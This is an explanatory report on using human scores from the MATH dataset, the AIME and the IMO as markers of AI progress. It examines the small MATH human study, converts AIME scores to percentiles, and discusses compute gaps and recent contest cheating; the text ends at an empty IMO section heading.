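# Human baselines in competition mathematics: the MATH dataset, the AIME and the IMO as markers of AI progress

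## The exams, the dataset and what is being measured

Competition mathematics consists of short, self-contained problems that school students solve under a time limit and without a calculator. The problems require little theory beyond the school syllabus, but routine methods solve few of the harder ones, and contests at successive levels sort students finely by skill. Researchers have used such problems to track the progress of language models since 2021. People of known skill have been scored on the same problems, so researchers can compare a model's score with human scores.

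The question is how far apart, in time and in computation, language models passed novice, strong and elite human scores. "Novice" is a relative term here. The lowest human score in common use, 40% on a dataset called MATH, belongs to a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics. A student who scores zero on the AIME, an invitational exam, has normally beaten most of the entrants in the qualifying contest.

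### From the AMC to the IMO

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 10 and AMC 12), the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), to which each country sends a team, is the level above these contests.

| Exam | Who sits it | Length | Problems and answers | Scoring | Proofs? |
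|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | Students in grade 10 or below, under 17.5 years old | 75 minutes | 25, multiple choice | 6 points if right, 1.5 if blank, 0 if wrong; maximum 150 | No |
| AMC 12 | Students in grade 12 or below, under 19.5 years old | 75 minutes | 25, multiple choice | As for the AMC 10 | No |
| AIME | High scorers on the AMC 10 or AMC 12 | 3 hours | 15, each answer a whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 point per right answer; maximum 15 | No |
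| USAMO | High scorers on the AMC 12 and AIME combined | 9 hours over two days | 6, written solutions | 0 to 7 points each; maximum 42 | Yes |
| IMO | Up to six students per country | 9 hours over two days | 6, written solutions | 0 to 7 points each; maximum 42 | Yes |

Over 300,000 students take an AMC contest, according to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*. The AMC 10 leaves out trigonometry and advanced algebra, while the AMC 12 covers the whole high school curriculum except calculus. Under MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025), students may bring only writing utensils, scratch paper, a ruler, a compass and an eraser to their desks. Art of Problem Solving, an online school for contest mathematics, points out that the scoring penalises guessing, because a blind guess among a question's five options earns 1.2 points on average and a blank earns 1.5.

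The AIME gives no answer choices, and a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The MAA rates AIME questions as much more difficult than those on the AMC. The exam has two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, and a student may take only one. A model can be tested on both, so its reported score may cover 30 problems, while a student's covers 15.

Entry to the USAMO depends on an index that adds a multiple of the AIME score to the AMC 12 score. The multiplier is 20 on the MAA's page about its invitational contests but still 10 on its policies page, so working backwards from a qualifying index requires knowing which one applied. The USAMO and its junior counterpart together take about 500 students a year. About 60 of them go on to a summer training camp, and six of those make the American IMO team.

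IMO contestants are still at school and at most about twenty years old. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the problems should be new, which makes each year's paper a fairer test of a model than an old one whose solutions are widely available online. The team's own leaders assess each script, coordinators supplied by the host country assess it independently against an approved marking scheme, and the two sides then agree on a whole-number score out of seven. Only a complete and correct proof receives full credit, according to Art of Problem Solving's *International Mathematical Olympiad*. Medals depend on how a contestant ranks against that year's field.

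A few lines of code can mark any number of AIME attempts, but IMO scripts need expert readers, so a claim that a model reached some IMO score is only as reliable as the grading. The AIME also gives the full point for a correct answer guessed from a pattern in small cases, whereas the same insight without a proof earns at most a point or two at the IMO.

### The MATH dataset

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from the AMC, the AIME and other high school contests, with 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. Each problem has a worked solution and belongs to one of seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, and precalculus.

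Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and those they find hardest are level 5, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. As a rough guide, the first questions of the AMC 8, a middle school contest, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

Two of the paper's sample problems show the range of difficulty. The easy one is to count the different pairs someone could pick from six marbles, when three are yellow and indistinguishable and the others are red, green and blue. There are six ways to pick two different colours out of four, plus the pair of yellows, so the answer is 7.

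The hard problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1. Adding 1 to both sides gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. The number 1 + i has length √2 and lies at an angle of 45° in the complex plane, so its square roots have length ∜2 and lie at 22.5° and 202.5°. The real parts of x are therefore −1 + ∜2·cos 22.5° and −1 − ∜2·cos 22.5°. Their product is 1 − √2·cos² 22.5°, which simplifies to (1 − √2)/2, or about −0.21. A good student in the last year of school could do each step, but it is hard to see which steps to take, and a slip in any of them makes the answer wrong.

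Marking is automatic. The model must produce the answer itself, with no options to choose from, and put it in a box using a LaTeX typesetting command. A program then compares the boxed answer with the reference answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignoring spaces, and accepting an answer with or without its units. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached by a false argument. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which they asked a small model, a version of GPT-2, for the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b) where a and b are positive, a is greater than b, and ab = 8. The model wrote down a false inequality, drew further false conclusions from it, and boxed 8, which the program counts as solved because 8 is the correct answer.

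Later testers have changed both the problems and the marking. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses only the 1,324 level 5 problems, a little over a quarter of the test set, because models had come close to the maximum score on the rest. It checks answers in three ways: by comparing text, by a symbolic comparison that recognises 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and by using a second language model as a judge. The same answers can score differently under each method, so when a model's score is close to the human score, the choice of method may determine whether the model passes it.

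MATH and the AIME also overlap. Old AIME problems make up part of MATH's top difficulty level, so progress on one does not independently confirm progress on the other. Because MATH is a fixed collection from public sources, its problems and solutions may also appear in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the risk grows each year the dataset is in circulation.

### Markers, crossings and gaps

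A *marker* is a human score on a named exam or dataset, used as a fixed point for comparison. Examples are the PhD student's 40% and a three-time IMO gold medallist's 90% on MATH. A score of 10 out of 15 on a particular year's AIME could be another.

A *crossing* is the first time a model scores at or above a marker under stated conditions. Suppose the marker is 10 out of 15 on the AIME, a model released in March scores 8, and one released in September scores 11. The crossing is then in September. But if the March model could score 10 by answering every question 64 times and submitting its most common answer (a majority vote), the crossing would move to March even though the model is the same, so a crossing date means almost nothing without its conditions.

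The *gap* is the distance between two crossings, and it can be measured in time. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts models and groups of people on one scale built from many benchmarks. On that scale, AI passed "skilled generalists" in February 2024 and "domain experts" in May 2025, a gap of 15 months. The paper also shows how easily human scores can be matched to the wrong set of problems. It enters the 40% and the 90% as scores on level 5 of MATH, but the people who earned them answered problems from all five levels. They would probably have done worse on level 5 alone, so the scale overstates their ability.

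A gap can also be measured in computation, for which the natural unit is the *order of magnitude* (OOM), a factor of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. The MATH paper provides an extreme example. Its best model scored 6.9%, and accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, by Hendrycks and colleagues' extrapolation, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, had 175 billion, nearly 24 OOMs fewer. They reasonably concluded that the field would need better algorithms.

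*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a thousand chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses this figure as the threshold for presuming that a model poses "systemic risks". Epoch AI also counts models above 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of that amount.

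*Inference compute* is the compute a trained model uses to answer questions. Models write in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word, and a given model's inference compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it writes. A majority vote over 64 answers of 10,000 tokens each takes about 640 times as much compute as one answer of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 2.8 orders of magnitude with no change in training compute.

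Counting raw operations leaves out improvements in methods. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) accounts for these with *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 methods may be worth ten with 2020 methods. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP crosses a low marker, and that 18 months later a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP crosses a high one. The gap in training compute is two orders of magnitude. If better methods made each of the later operations worth ten of the earlier ones, the gap in effective compute is three orders of magnitude.

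These gaps matter because people use them as evidence of how long AI will take to pass through the human range. Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them by dividing the extra effective compute needed, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), by the OOMs gained each year. The best guess is that four OOMs are needed, with anything from one to eight plausible; at half an OOM a year, four OOMs take eight years. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each OOM improves AI by roughly one standard deviation of human ability within a profession, based partly on the AIME scores of successive OpenAI models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the human range to define superintelligence, as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median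 professional. Precedents from other fields differ widely. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), whereas image classifiers took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

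### The steps of the measurement

The human side comes first, because an error in a marker carries through to everything after it.

1. Read the human scores in the MATH paper, which come from six people and twenty problems, and decide how much weight each can bear.
2. Turn an AIME score into a percentile, keeping in mind that the other students in the ranking had all qualified for the exam.
3. Turn an IMO score into a medal level for the year in question.
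4. Date the crossings on MATH and the AIME, and record for each whether the model had one attempt or many and whether it could have seen the problems before.
5. Date the crossings of the IMO medal cutoffs, where it also matters who graded the proofs and how long the system worked.
6. Estimate the training compute of the model at each crossing and express the gaps in OOMs.
7. Count the compute spent on answering, which can differ by several OOMs between two models with the same score.
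8. Judge what the gaps say about the speed of AI through the human range, and how far the result extends beyond exams.

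## Reading the human scores in the MATH paper

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a "rough but informative" comparison with people, so they drew 20 problems at random from the MATH test set and gave them to six university students. The students had one hour and had to do every calculation by hand.

| Score | Percentage | 95% interval | Description of the student in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/20 | 40% | 22% to 61% | Does not like mathematics |
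| 13/20 | 65% | 43% to 82% | Ambivalent toward mathematics |
| 14/20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | Likes mathematics |
| 15/20 | 75% | 53% to 89% | Likes mathematics |
| 18/20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | Perfect score on the AMC 10; attended the USAMO several times |
| 18/20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | Three-time IMO gold medallist |

The paper gives no error bars. The intervals in the table come from a standard formula, and they are wide because the test had only 20 problems.

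The paper describes the three students in the middle only by how much they like mathematics. Its introduction also identifies the lowest scorer as a PhD student in computer science. Scores rise with liking for mathematics, but the paper doesn't mention which mathematics courses these four had taken or whether any of them had entered a contest. The top two have competition records, which an outsider can interpret. The paper also doesn't explain how the six were found. Because two of them were olympiad competitors, the group's average of 72% (86 correct answers out of 120) is probably higher than university students in general would manage.

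### How two scores became the standard

People usually quote the scores of 40% for a PhD student and 90% for an IMO gold medallist. Hendrycks and colleagues gave only these two scores in the short version of the paper, for a workshop at the 2021 ICLR machine learning conference. They left out the number of problems, the time limit and the rule about hand calculation, so a reader could easily assume that both people worked through a large part of the dataset.

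The workshop version also attributes the 40% to "a computer science PhD", which could mean someone who had finished the degree. The final version, for the NeurIPS conference later that year, describes this person as a PhD student "who does not especially like mathematics". Its introduction still mentions only the two familiar scores, and the other four appear in a single paragraph several pages later.

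Some later papers relabeled the MATH paper's human scores. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a collection of exam questions for testing language models, lists 40 as the average human score on MATH and 90 as the top score. The caption of its main chart defines "average" as the average of all test takers and "top" as the top 1%. Both numbers come from the MATH paper, where 40% is the lowest of six scores.

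This error affects one of their headline results. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 47.7% of AGIEval's 1,000 MATH problems, a score that would have beaten only one of the six students. But Zhong and colleagues count mathematics competitions among the exams on which it beat the average human.

The participant who scored 40% was a PhD student, and the MATH paper gives no field or degree for the other five. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, however, describes the participants as computer science undergraduates who scored between 40% and 90%.

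People online also cite a score of about 75% for "a Berkeley PhD student". They attribute it to a 2021 blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, about forecasts of MATH scores. Steinhardt's later review of those forecasts, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), does not repeat the figure, and the MATH paper does not describe any participant that way. It does include a student who likes mathematics and scored 15 out of 20 (75%). Seven of the paper's eight authors were at Berkeley, so this is probably the same person. If so, two PhD students scored 35 points apart on the same test, which would make "PhD student level" nearly useless as a marker.

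### What twenty problems can settle

Suppose a student would solve 40% of the 5,000 test problems at this pace. On a random 20 of them, that student would get between 6 and 10 right about three times in four. The rest of the time, the choice of problems alone would put the score outside that range.

A Wilson interval works in the other direction. It starts from the observed score and gives the range of full-test scores that are reasonably compatible with it. If *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of problems and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

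- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 8 out of 20, *p* is 0.4 and *z*²/*n* is 0.192. The centre is 0.496/1.192, or 0.416, and the half-width is 0.235/1.192, or 0.197, so the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. For 18 out of 20, the centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an upper limit of 103% for 18 out of 20.

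A model that answers all 5,000 problems has very little sampling error. If it scores 40%, the interval is about 1.4 points either way. When a model passes the student's 40%, nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from the human score. The student might have scored 25% or 60% on the full test set, in which case the model would have passed the student earlier or later than it appears. Estimating the student's score to within five points either way would take about 370 problems, or more than 18 hours at the pace of the original test.

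The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the sampling of problems. It describes one student, and another PhD student who dislikes mathematics might score much higher or lower. We can't estimate how much such students vary from a single person's score.

The only two different scores whose intervals do not overlap with each other are 8/20 and 18/20, so by this criterion the test distinguishes only between people with those scores. But overlap is a crude criterion, because the six people apparently worked on the same 20 problems, and an easy sample would have raised all their scores together.

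A better method is to take two students and look only at the problems that one solved and the other missed. If the two are equally good, each of these problems is like a coin toss. The paper gives totals only, without the results for each problem, but the totals limit what could have happened:

- **8 against 18.** In the arrangement least favourable to the stronger student, the weaker one solved both problems that the stronger one missed, and the stronger one solved twelve that the weaker one missed. A fair coin gives a split of 12 to 2 or more lopsided only about 1.3% of the time, so the test separates these students however the answers fell.
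- **13 against 18, or 8 against 13.** The most lopsided split possible is 5 to 0, which a fair coin produces about 6% of the time. That falls short of the usual 5% threshold, so the test can't separate them.
- **8 against 14 or 15.** The answer depends on which problems each student solved.
- **14 or 15 against 18.** The totals are too close for any arrangement to separate them.

The study is therefore good evidence that the lowest scorer was weaker than the two highest. It can't firmly place the three students in between, but their scores are still useful. If a model scores 70%, it looks more than halfway from novice to champion when compared with only the two human scores usually quoted. When compared with all six, its score looks like that of a student who likes mathematics and has no stated contest record.

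### The ceiling at the top

The two highest scorers each got 18 of the 20 problems right, although one had won three IMO golds, a far stronger record than the other's several trips to the USAMO. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the medallist's two misses were due only to small arithmetic errors, so the medallist knew how to solve all 20 problems.

The test had no problems hard enough to separate these two. A random sample of 20 would include only about five level 5 problems, and even the hardest of those are roughly at AIME level. For people this strong, the score mostly reflects how reliably they calculate quickly by hand.

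Chance also makes it hard to rank high scorers on a 20-problem test. If two people who would score 93% and 98% on the full test set each got 20 random problems, the stronger one would score higher about 63% of the time, they would tie 27% of the time, and the weaker one would score higher 10% of the time. A longer test would reduce this noise, but experts could still reach the maximum score, since Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% "given enough time".

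Calling 90% on MATH "IMO gold medallist level" therefore overstates what the score means. "USAMO participant level" would fit equally well, since the other student who scored 90% was a USAMO participant. It would be more accurate to call 90% the score of a strong competitor working quickly. A model that reaches 92% has passed that mark, but this is weak evidence that it could win a medal at the IMO, where the problems are much harder and the answers are proofs.

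### Whether 40% is a novice score

The six students had an hour for 20 problems, or three minutes each. The AMC allows the same time per problem, but it gives students five answers to choose from. The AIME allows twelve minutes per problem, so the six students had a quarter of the original contestants' time for any AIME problem in their sample.

It is unclear how much the time limit hurt the student who scored 8, because the paper doesn't report how many of the twelve misses were wrong answers and how many were problems the student never reached. If the student ran out of time on five problems they could have solved, their score without a limit would have been 13 out of 20, or 65%. If they didn't know the methods, a whole afternoon might have added only a point or two. Both are plausible, and in the first case the standard novice marker would rise to an ordinary student's score.

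A basic calculator would probably have helped the medallist more than the lowest scorer, because it prevents arithmetic slips, apparently the only mistakes the medallist made, but is little use to someone who doesn't know how to start. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who helped to collect the human scores confirms that the students had no calculator, and adds that a powerful one makes many AIME problems dramatically easier. A calculator that runs programs can often try all 1,000 possible answers. Some of the easier MATH problems only require evaluating an expression, which algebra software can do directly. A model that can write and run code is therefore working under different rules from the six students, and its score shouldn't be counted as passing theirs.

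Whether 40% is a low score also depends on the comparison group. Planned Obsolescence estimates that most college-educated adults would solve well under half of the problems. The MATH study can't confirm this, since five of its six participants scored above half, but the estimate is reasonable. Many graduates haven't used trigonometry or complex numbers for years, if they ever learned them. A computer science PhD student, even one who dislikes mathematics, has had more training in it than most adults.

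"Novice" is a fair label for someone with a technical education who doesn't like contest problems, but not for a typical adult, who would probably score lower. A measurement that starts at 40% therefore leaves out the bottom of the human range. Starting from the students who like mathematics, at 70% to 75%, leaves out much more of it and puts 90% only 15 to 20 points away, compared with 50 points from the usual starting point. Two people could report very different gaps from the same model scores because they chose different students as the lower marker.

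### Later human tests

The MATH study is small, but its conditions are clearer than those of many other human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 reported a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit.

The study does less well against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. Under that standard, a report should state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the researchers recruited them. Ideally, the researchers should also calculate in advance how large a sample they need to detect a difference of a given size. Of these details, Hendrycks and colleagues give the number of people and some of their qualifications.

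Nobody seems to have repeated the human test on MATH with more people or more problems. In *Findings of MEGA*, Adewumi, Simistira Liwicki and colleagues (2025) drew 60 problems from the MATH test set and asked university students which of two styles of explanation, both written by language models, was better for learning. The study provides no new human score.

*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) reports a larger test with different problems. Its 35 participants were Ukrainians aged 13 to 18 with experience of mathematics competitions. They were split into five groups of seven, and each group received a different set of 25 combinatorics problems, for a total of 875 human attempts, compared with 120 in the MATH study. For its comparison with models, the paper counted the top five in each group as human experts, a generous label for five of every seven participants. Because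 all the problems were in combinatorics, the scores can't replace the human scores on MATH.

*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, tested people under much looser rules. Participants had a nominal four and a half hours and could use programming environments, computer algebra systems and internet searches, but not language models. They received $340 each. Conditions varied somewhat between sessions, which *Soohak* acknowledges may have added variation to the scores.

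## Turning an AIME score into a human percentile

Human performance is far better documented on the AIME than on MATH. Thousands of students take the AIME every year under the same rules, and the MAA has published how many got each score. With these counts, we can convert a score into a percentile among AIME students, and with qualification rates, we can estimate a rough percentile among all AMC entrants.

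### Who gets to sit the exam

The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12 to take the AIME. A few students qualify through the USA Mathematical Talent Search, a free proof-writing contest. The two percentages are minimums, though people often quote them as exact. In 2011, 3,128 of the 70,919 AMC 10A entrants, or 4.4%, qualified for the AIME, according to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*. The encyclopedia article *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* puts the shares since 2022 at about 13% to 15% of AMC 12 entrants and 6% to 8% of AMC 10 entrants.

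The qualifying scores for the 2025-26 season fit that account. All of them are below the score that marked the top 5%, according to figures from Areteem, an institute that prepares students for contests.

| Contest | AIME cutoff, fall 2024 | AIME cutoff, fall 2025 | Top 5%, fall 2025 | Top 1%, fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10A | 94.5 | 105 | 112.5 | 136.5 |
| AMC 10B | 105 | 99 | 105 | 133.5 |
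| AMC 12A | 85.5 | 96 | 127.5 | 150 |
| AMC 12B | 88.5 | 100.5 | 127.5 | 145.5 |

A score of 96 on the AMC 12 takes 13 to 16 right answers out of 25, depending on how many questions the student leaves blank. Pengi AI's *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds* (2025) gives the average on the 2025 AMC 12A as 64.44, which a student can reach with 6 to 10 right answers.

The size of the AMC field is less certain. The MAA's total of about 300,000 students a year includes the AMC 8, according to Tatler's *Solutions for Sale*. MAA's *2011 AMC 10 A and B Contest Score Distributions* and the matching tables for the AMC 12 show 104,642 entries for the AMC 10 and 105,507 for the AMC 12, though some students enter on both the A and the B date. The field has probably shrunk since then. The Saratoga Falcon, a school newspaper, reports around 300 perfect scores on the 2025 AMC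 12A, and the cutoff for the top 1% was a perfect score. If those students made up about 1% of the field, about 30,000 people took the contest, compared with 74,662 in 2011.

AMC entrants are not typical students either. They attend a school or training centre that offers the contest, and most presumably like mathematics. At Lakeside School, about 30 of the roughly 50 students who enter each year qualify for the AIME, several times the overall rate.

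### How AIME scores are distributed

From 2014 to 2025 the median AIME score was always 4, 5 or 6 out of 15. The mean ranged from 4.28 on the AIME I in 2023 to 6.63 on the AIME II in 2015. These figures come from the list in *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, which stops at 2025.

| Year | AIME I mean | AIME I median | AIME II mean | AIME II median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.44 | 5 | 5.42 | 5 |
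| 2022 | 4.82 | 4 | 4.40 | 4 |
| 2023 | 4.28 | 4 | 4.40 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5.89 | 5 | 5.45 | 5 |
| 2025 | 6.16 | 6 | 6.24 | 6 |

Means and medians don't show how rare a high score is. The fullest source on this is the MAA's *10 AIME Scores*, which counts the students at every score in 2010. Pengi AI's *Math Competition Performance 2022-2023 Roundup* (2022) gives the scores at a few ranks for 2023, and its mean matches that of the AIME I. The table below gives the score of the student at each rank. The 2010 figures are calculated from the MAA's counts.

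| Paper | Median | Top 25% | Top 5% | Top 2.5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 AIME I | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 2010 AIME II | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 2023 AIME I | 4 | 6 | between 6 and 11 | 11 | 13 |

A score of 13 marked the top 1% on all three papers, but the middle of the distribution shifted a lot. A 6 placed in the top quarter on the AIME I in 2023 but was the median in 2025. The problems may have become easier or the students stronger. Selection may matter too, since averages were low in 2022 and 2023, just as the MAA began to admit a larger share of AMC entrants to the AIME.

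The median can also differ between the two papers in one season. In 2010 it was 3 on the AIME I and 6 on the AIME II. Some of that difference may come from the students, because those who take the alternate date are not a random sample of AIME participants. Since the median varies, a score can be converted to a percentile only for a specific year and paper.

### The cutoff for the national olympiads

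OpenAI's comparison of a model with the "top 500 students" draws on the number who go on each year to the USAMO or its junior counterpart, the USAJMO. Up to 2025, as MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) states, the index that selects them was:

- USAMO index = AMC 12 score + 10 × AIME score
- USAJMO index = AMC 10 score + 10 × AIME score

For the 2025-26 season, the MAA raised the AIME multiplier from 10 to 20. This doubled the maximum AIME contribution from 150 points to 300, while the AMC maximum stayed at 150. Under the old formula, a student with a perfect 150 on the AMC 12 and a 9 on the AIME would have had 240 points, almost level with the 241 of a student who scored 111 and 13. The new formula gives them 330 and 371.

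Qualifying for the USAMO depends on a student's combined AMC and AIME score, so no AIME score is enough by itself. In 2025 the combined cutoff for students who took the AMC 12A and the AIME I was 237, according to Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs*. A student with a perfect AMC score needed a 9 on the AIME. A student at the AMC's top 1% threshold of 135 needed an 11, and one at the top 5% threshold of 111 needed a 13. A student who had barely qualified for the AIME, with 85.5, would have missed the cutoff even with a perfect 15. A model that takes only the AIME has no AMC score, so anyone who says it "would have qualified" has to assume one.

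The cutoffs also change from year to year. Pengi AI's *The Ultimate Guide to USAMO & USAJMO (2025-2026)* (2025) lists cutoffs of 223 in 2023 and 245 in 2024 for the same pair of exams. The 22-point difference is worth more than two AIME problems under the old formula.

The MAA published no cutoffs for 2026. Its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) reports only that about the top 11% of AIME participants qualified for the USAMO or USAJMO. If that was again about 500 students, roughly 4,500 took the AIME, fewer than the 6,528 who took it in 2010. Students pooled their own results to estimate the missing cutoffs. Tatler's *Losing Meaning* describes two students who both reported an index of 378, though only one qualified. The two reports could both be correct, because the MAA can set a different cutoff for each combination of papers.

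### From 74% to a rank

Suppose a model averages 74% on AIME problems. Three steps turn that into a rough human rank.

1. Multiply 74% by 15 to get 11.1, and treat it as a score of 11. This assumes that an average over many attempts is comparable to one student's result from one sitting.
2. Find where 11 falls among AIME students. In 2010, 405 of the 6,528 students scored 11 or more, which is 6.2%. On the AIME I in 2023, 11 was the top 2.5% line. Take 5% as a round figure, which puts the model at about the 95th percentile of qualifiers. This assumes that the model's paper was about as hard as those papers, and that the field was about as strong.
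3. Multiply by the share of AMC entrants who reach the AIME. If 14% of AMC 12 entrants and 7% of AMC 10 entrants qualify, and the two contests are about equal in size as they were in 2011, the overall share is about 10%. Then 5% of 10% is 0.5%, or one AMC entrant in 200. This assumes that everyone who qualified sat the exam, and that nobody who missed the cutoff would have scored 11.

A lot of the uncertainty comes from the second step. In 2010, a score of 11 was in the top 4.7% on the AIME I and the top 8.1% on the AIME II. Using a range of 2.5% to 8% for this step gives a final answer between one in 400 and one in 125. Ties also matter, because the top 6.2% in 2010 includes the 197 students who scored exactly 11, and only 3.2% scored higher.

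An easy mistake in the third step is to use the official minimums of 5% for the AMC 12 and 2.5% for the AMC 10. That puts the overall share under 4% and the model at about one in 530, making the same score look nearly three times as exceptional.

The assumption about students who missed the cutoff can't be quite right, because AMC scores predict AIME scores only loosely. In MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants*, the nine students with perfect AMC scores scored from 2 to 13 on the AIME. Some students just below the cutoff could presumably have scored 11 too, which would lower the model's rank slightly. The rank is also based on AIME performance, so it doesn't imply that the model would score in the top 0.5% on the AMC itself, which rewards speed on easier problems.

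### One sitting and an average of many

A student's AIME score comes from one three-hour sitting without a calculator. Testers usually run a model several times and average the results, and some, such as the company Vals AI, include both of the year's exams. Vals AI also describes AIME students as the top 5% on the AMC 12, a figure that has been out of date since at least 2022.

Averaging a model's score over many runs removes luck that stays in a student's score. If the model in the example had an independent 74% chance on each problem, it would score from 9 to 13 in about 86% of single sittings. In the 2010 field, a 9 was in the top 15.5% and a 13 in the top 1.5%. Real models' scores probably vary less than this, since they solve some problems on every run and others on none, but one run is still a weak basis for a percentile.

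Luck also makes the conversion slightly understate the model's ability. The average score is about 5, so many more students would usually score 9 or 10 than 12 or 13. A student who gets an 11 is therefore more likely to have had a good day than a bad one, and would probably do a little worse on another paper. A model that averages 11 over many runs is better at the AIME than the typical student who scored 11 once.

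A model can have an advantage over human contestants if it can run code, has unlimited time or has seen the problems in training. There is no standard way to correct for these advantages, so a careful comparison states the test conditions and gives only an approximate percentile.

Students outside the United States and Canada can take the exams through partner organisations, but the MAA does not include their results in its system. A percentile based on MAA statistics is therefore a rank among students at American and Canadian schools.

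### Why the median is not a novice score

The median AIME score, about 5 out of 15, is official and comes from thousands of people, but it represents a high level of ability despite being low on the scale. If a tenth of AMC entrants reach the AIME, the median AIME student is at about the top 5% of AMC entrants, and AMC entrants are already better at mathematics than most people their age.

Nobody knows what an average AMC entrant would score on the AIME, because average entrants don't take it. Someone who gets 6 to 10 of the 25 AMC questions right, with the help of answer choices, would most likely score 0 or 1. Nearly everyone from a beginner to a fairly good AMC student would score in the bottom few points of the scale. A model could therefore improve most of the way from beginner to good student with little change in its AIME score.

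The range from the median AIME score to the top 1% therefore covers only a small part of human ability. In the worked example, it runs from about the top 5% of AMC entrants to the top 0.1%. The time models took to go from 5 to 13 is the time they took to go from the level of a strong student to that of the national elite. The 40% score on MATH, though a flawed baseline, is closer to a novice's score.

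### Leaks and inflated cutoffs

Cheating has made recent human scores less reliable, though it is hard to say by how much. After the AMC 12A leaked in 2023, The Saratoga Falcon reported that the MAA said it had identified and banned the test site responsible. The MAA let the results stand. In *Updated on Jan. 25th, 2024, AMC8 Results are out* (2024), the organiser of the test site at Rutgers University wrote of "obvious anomalies" in that site's scores.

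The fall 2025 exams were worse, with copies openly for sale online before students sat them, according to Javeri's *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (2026). More than 250 students got perfect scores on the AMC 12A, up from a previous high of 46 by *Tatler*'s account. The top 1% cutoffs for the two AMC 12 papers, 150 and 145.5, were the highest ever (El Estoque, *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads*, 2026). The MAA told *Tatler* that it had confirmed violations and disqualified students, some for life, but would not give numbers.

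The AIME cutoffs rose at the same time, by 10.5 points on the AMC 12A and 12 on the AMC 12B. *Tatler* puts the jump at nearly 20, which doesn't match the published cutoffs. The perfect scores alone can't account for a rise of that size, though many students blame the cheaters. On the 2011 AMC 12A, almost 2% of entrants got the score at the 14% mark, so removing the top 1% of entrants would lower the cutoff by about one step, or 1.5 points.

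The average score on the AMC 12A also rose, by about 8 points from 2024 to 2025, according to figures that Pengi AI reprints from a tutoring company. If 1% of entrants had cheated their way from an average score to a perfect one, the overall average would have risen by less than a point. Either an easier paper or cheating by a much larger group who avoided suspicious perfect scores would explain most of the rise, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between them.

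Cheating could bias a model's percentile in either direction. Students who bought AMC answers and then took an AIME that hadn't leaked would lower the AIME scores, making the model's percentile look too high. A leaked AIME would raise the scores and make the percentile look too low. *Tatler* verified that someone posted the 2026 AIME II online hours before the exam began. The 2010 counts are less exposed to this problem, but those students came through a narrower selection, so the counts are a better guide to the spread of AIME scores than to how a particular score ranks today.

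## Turning an IMO score into a medal level

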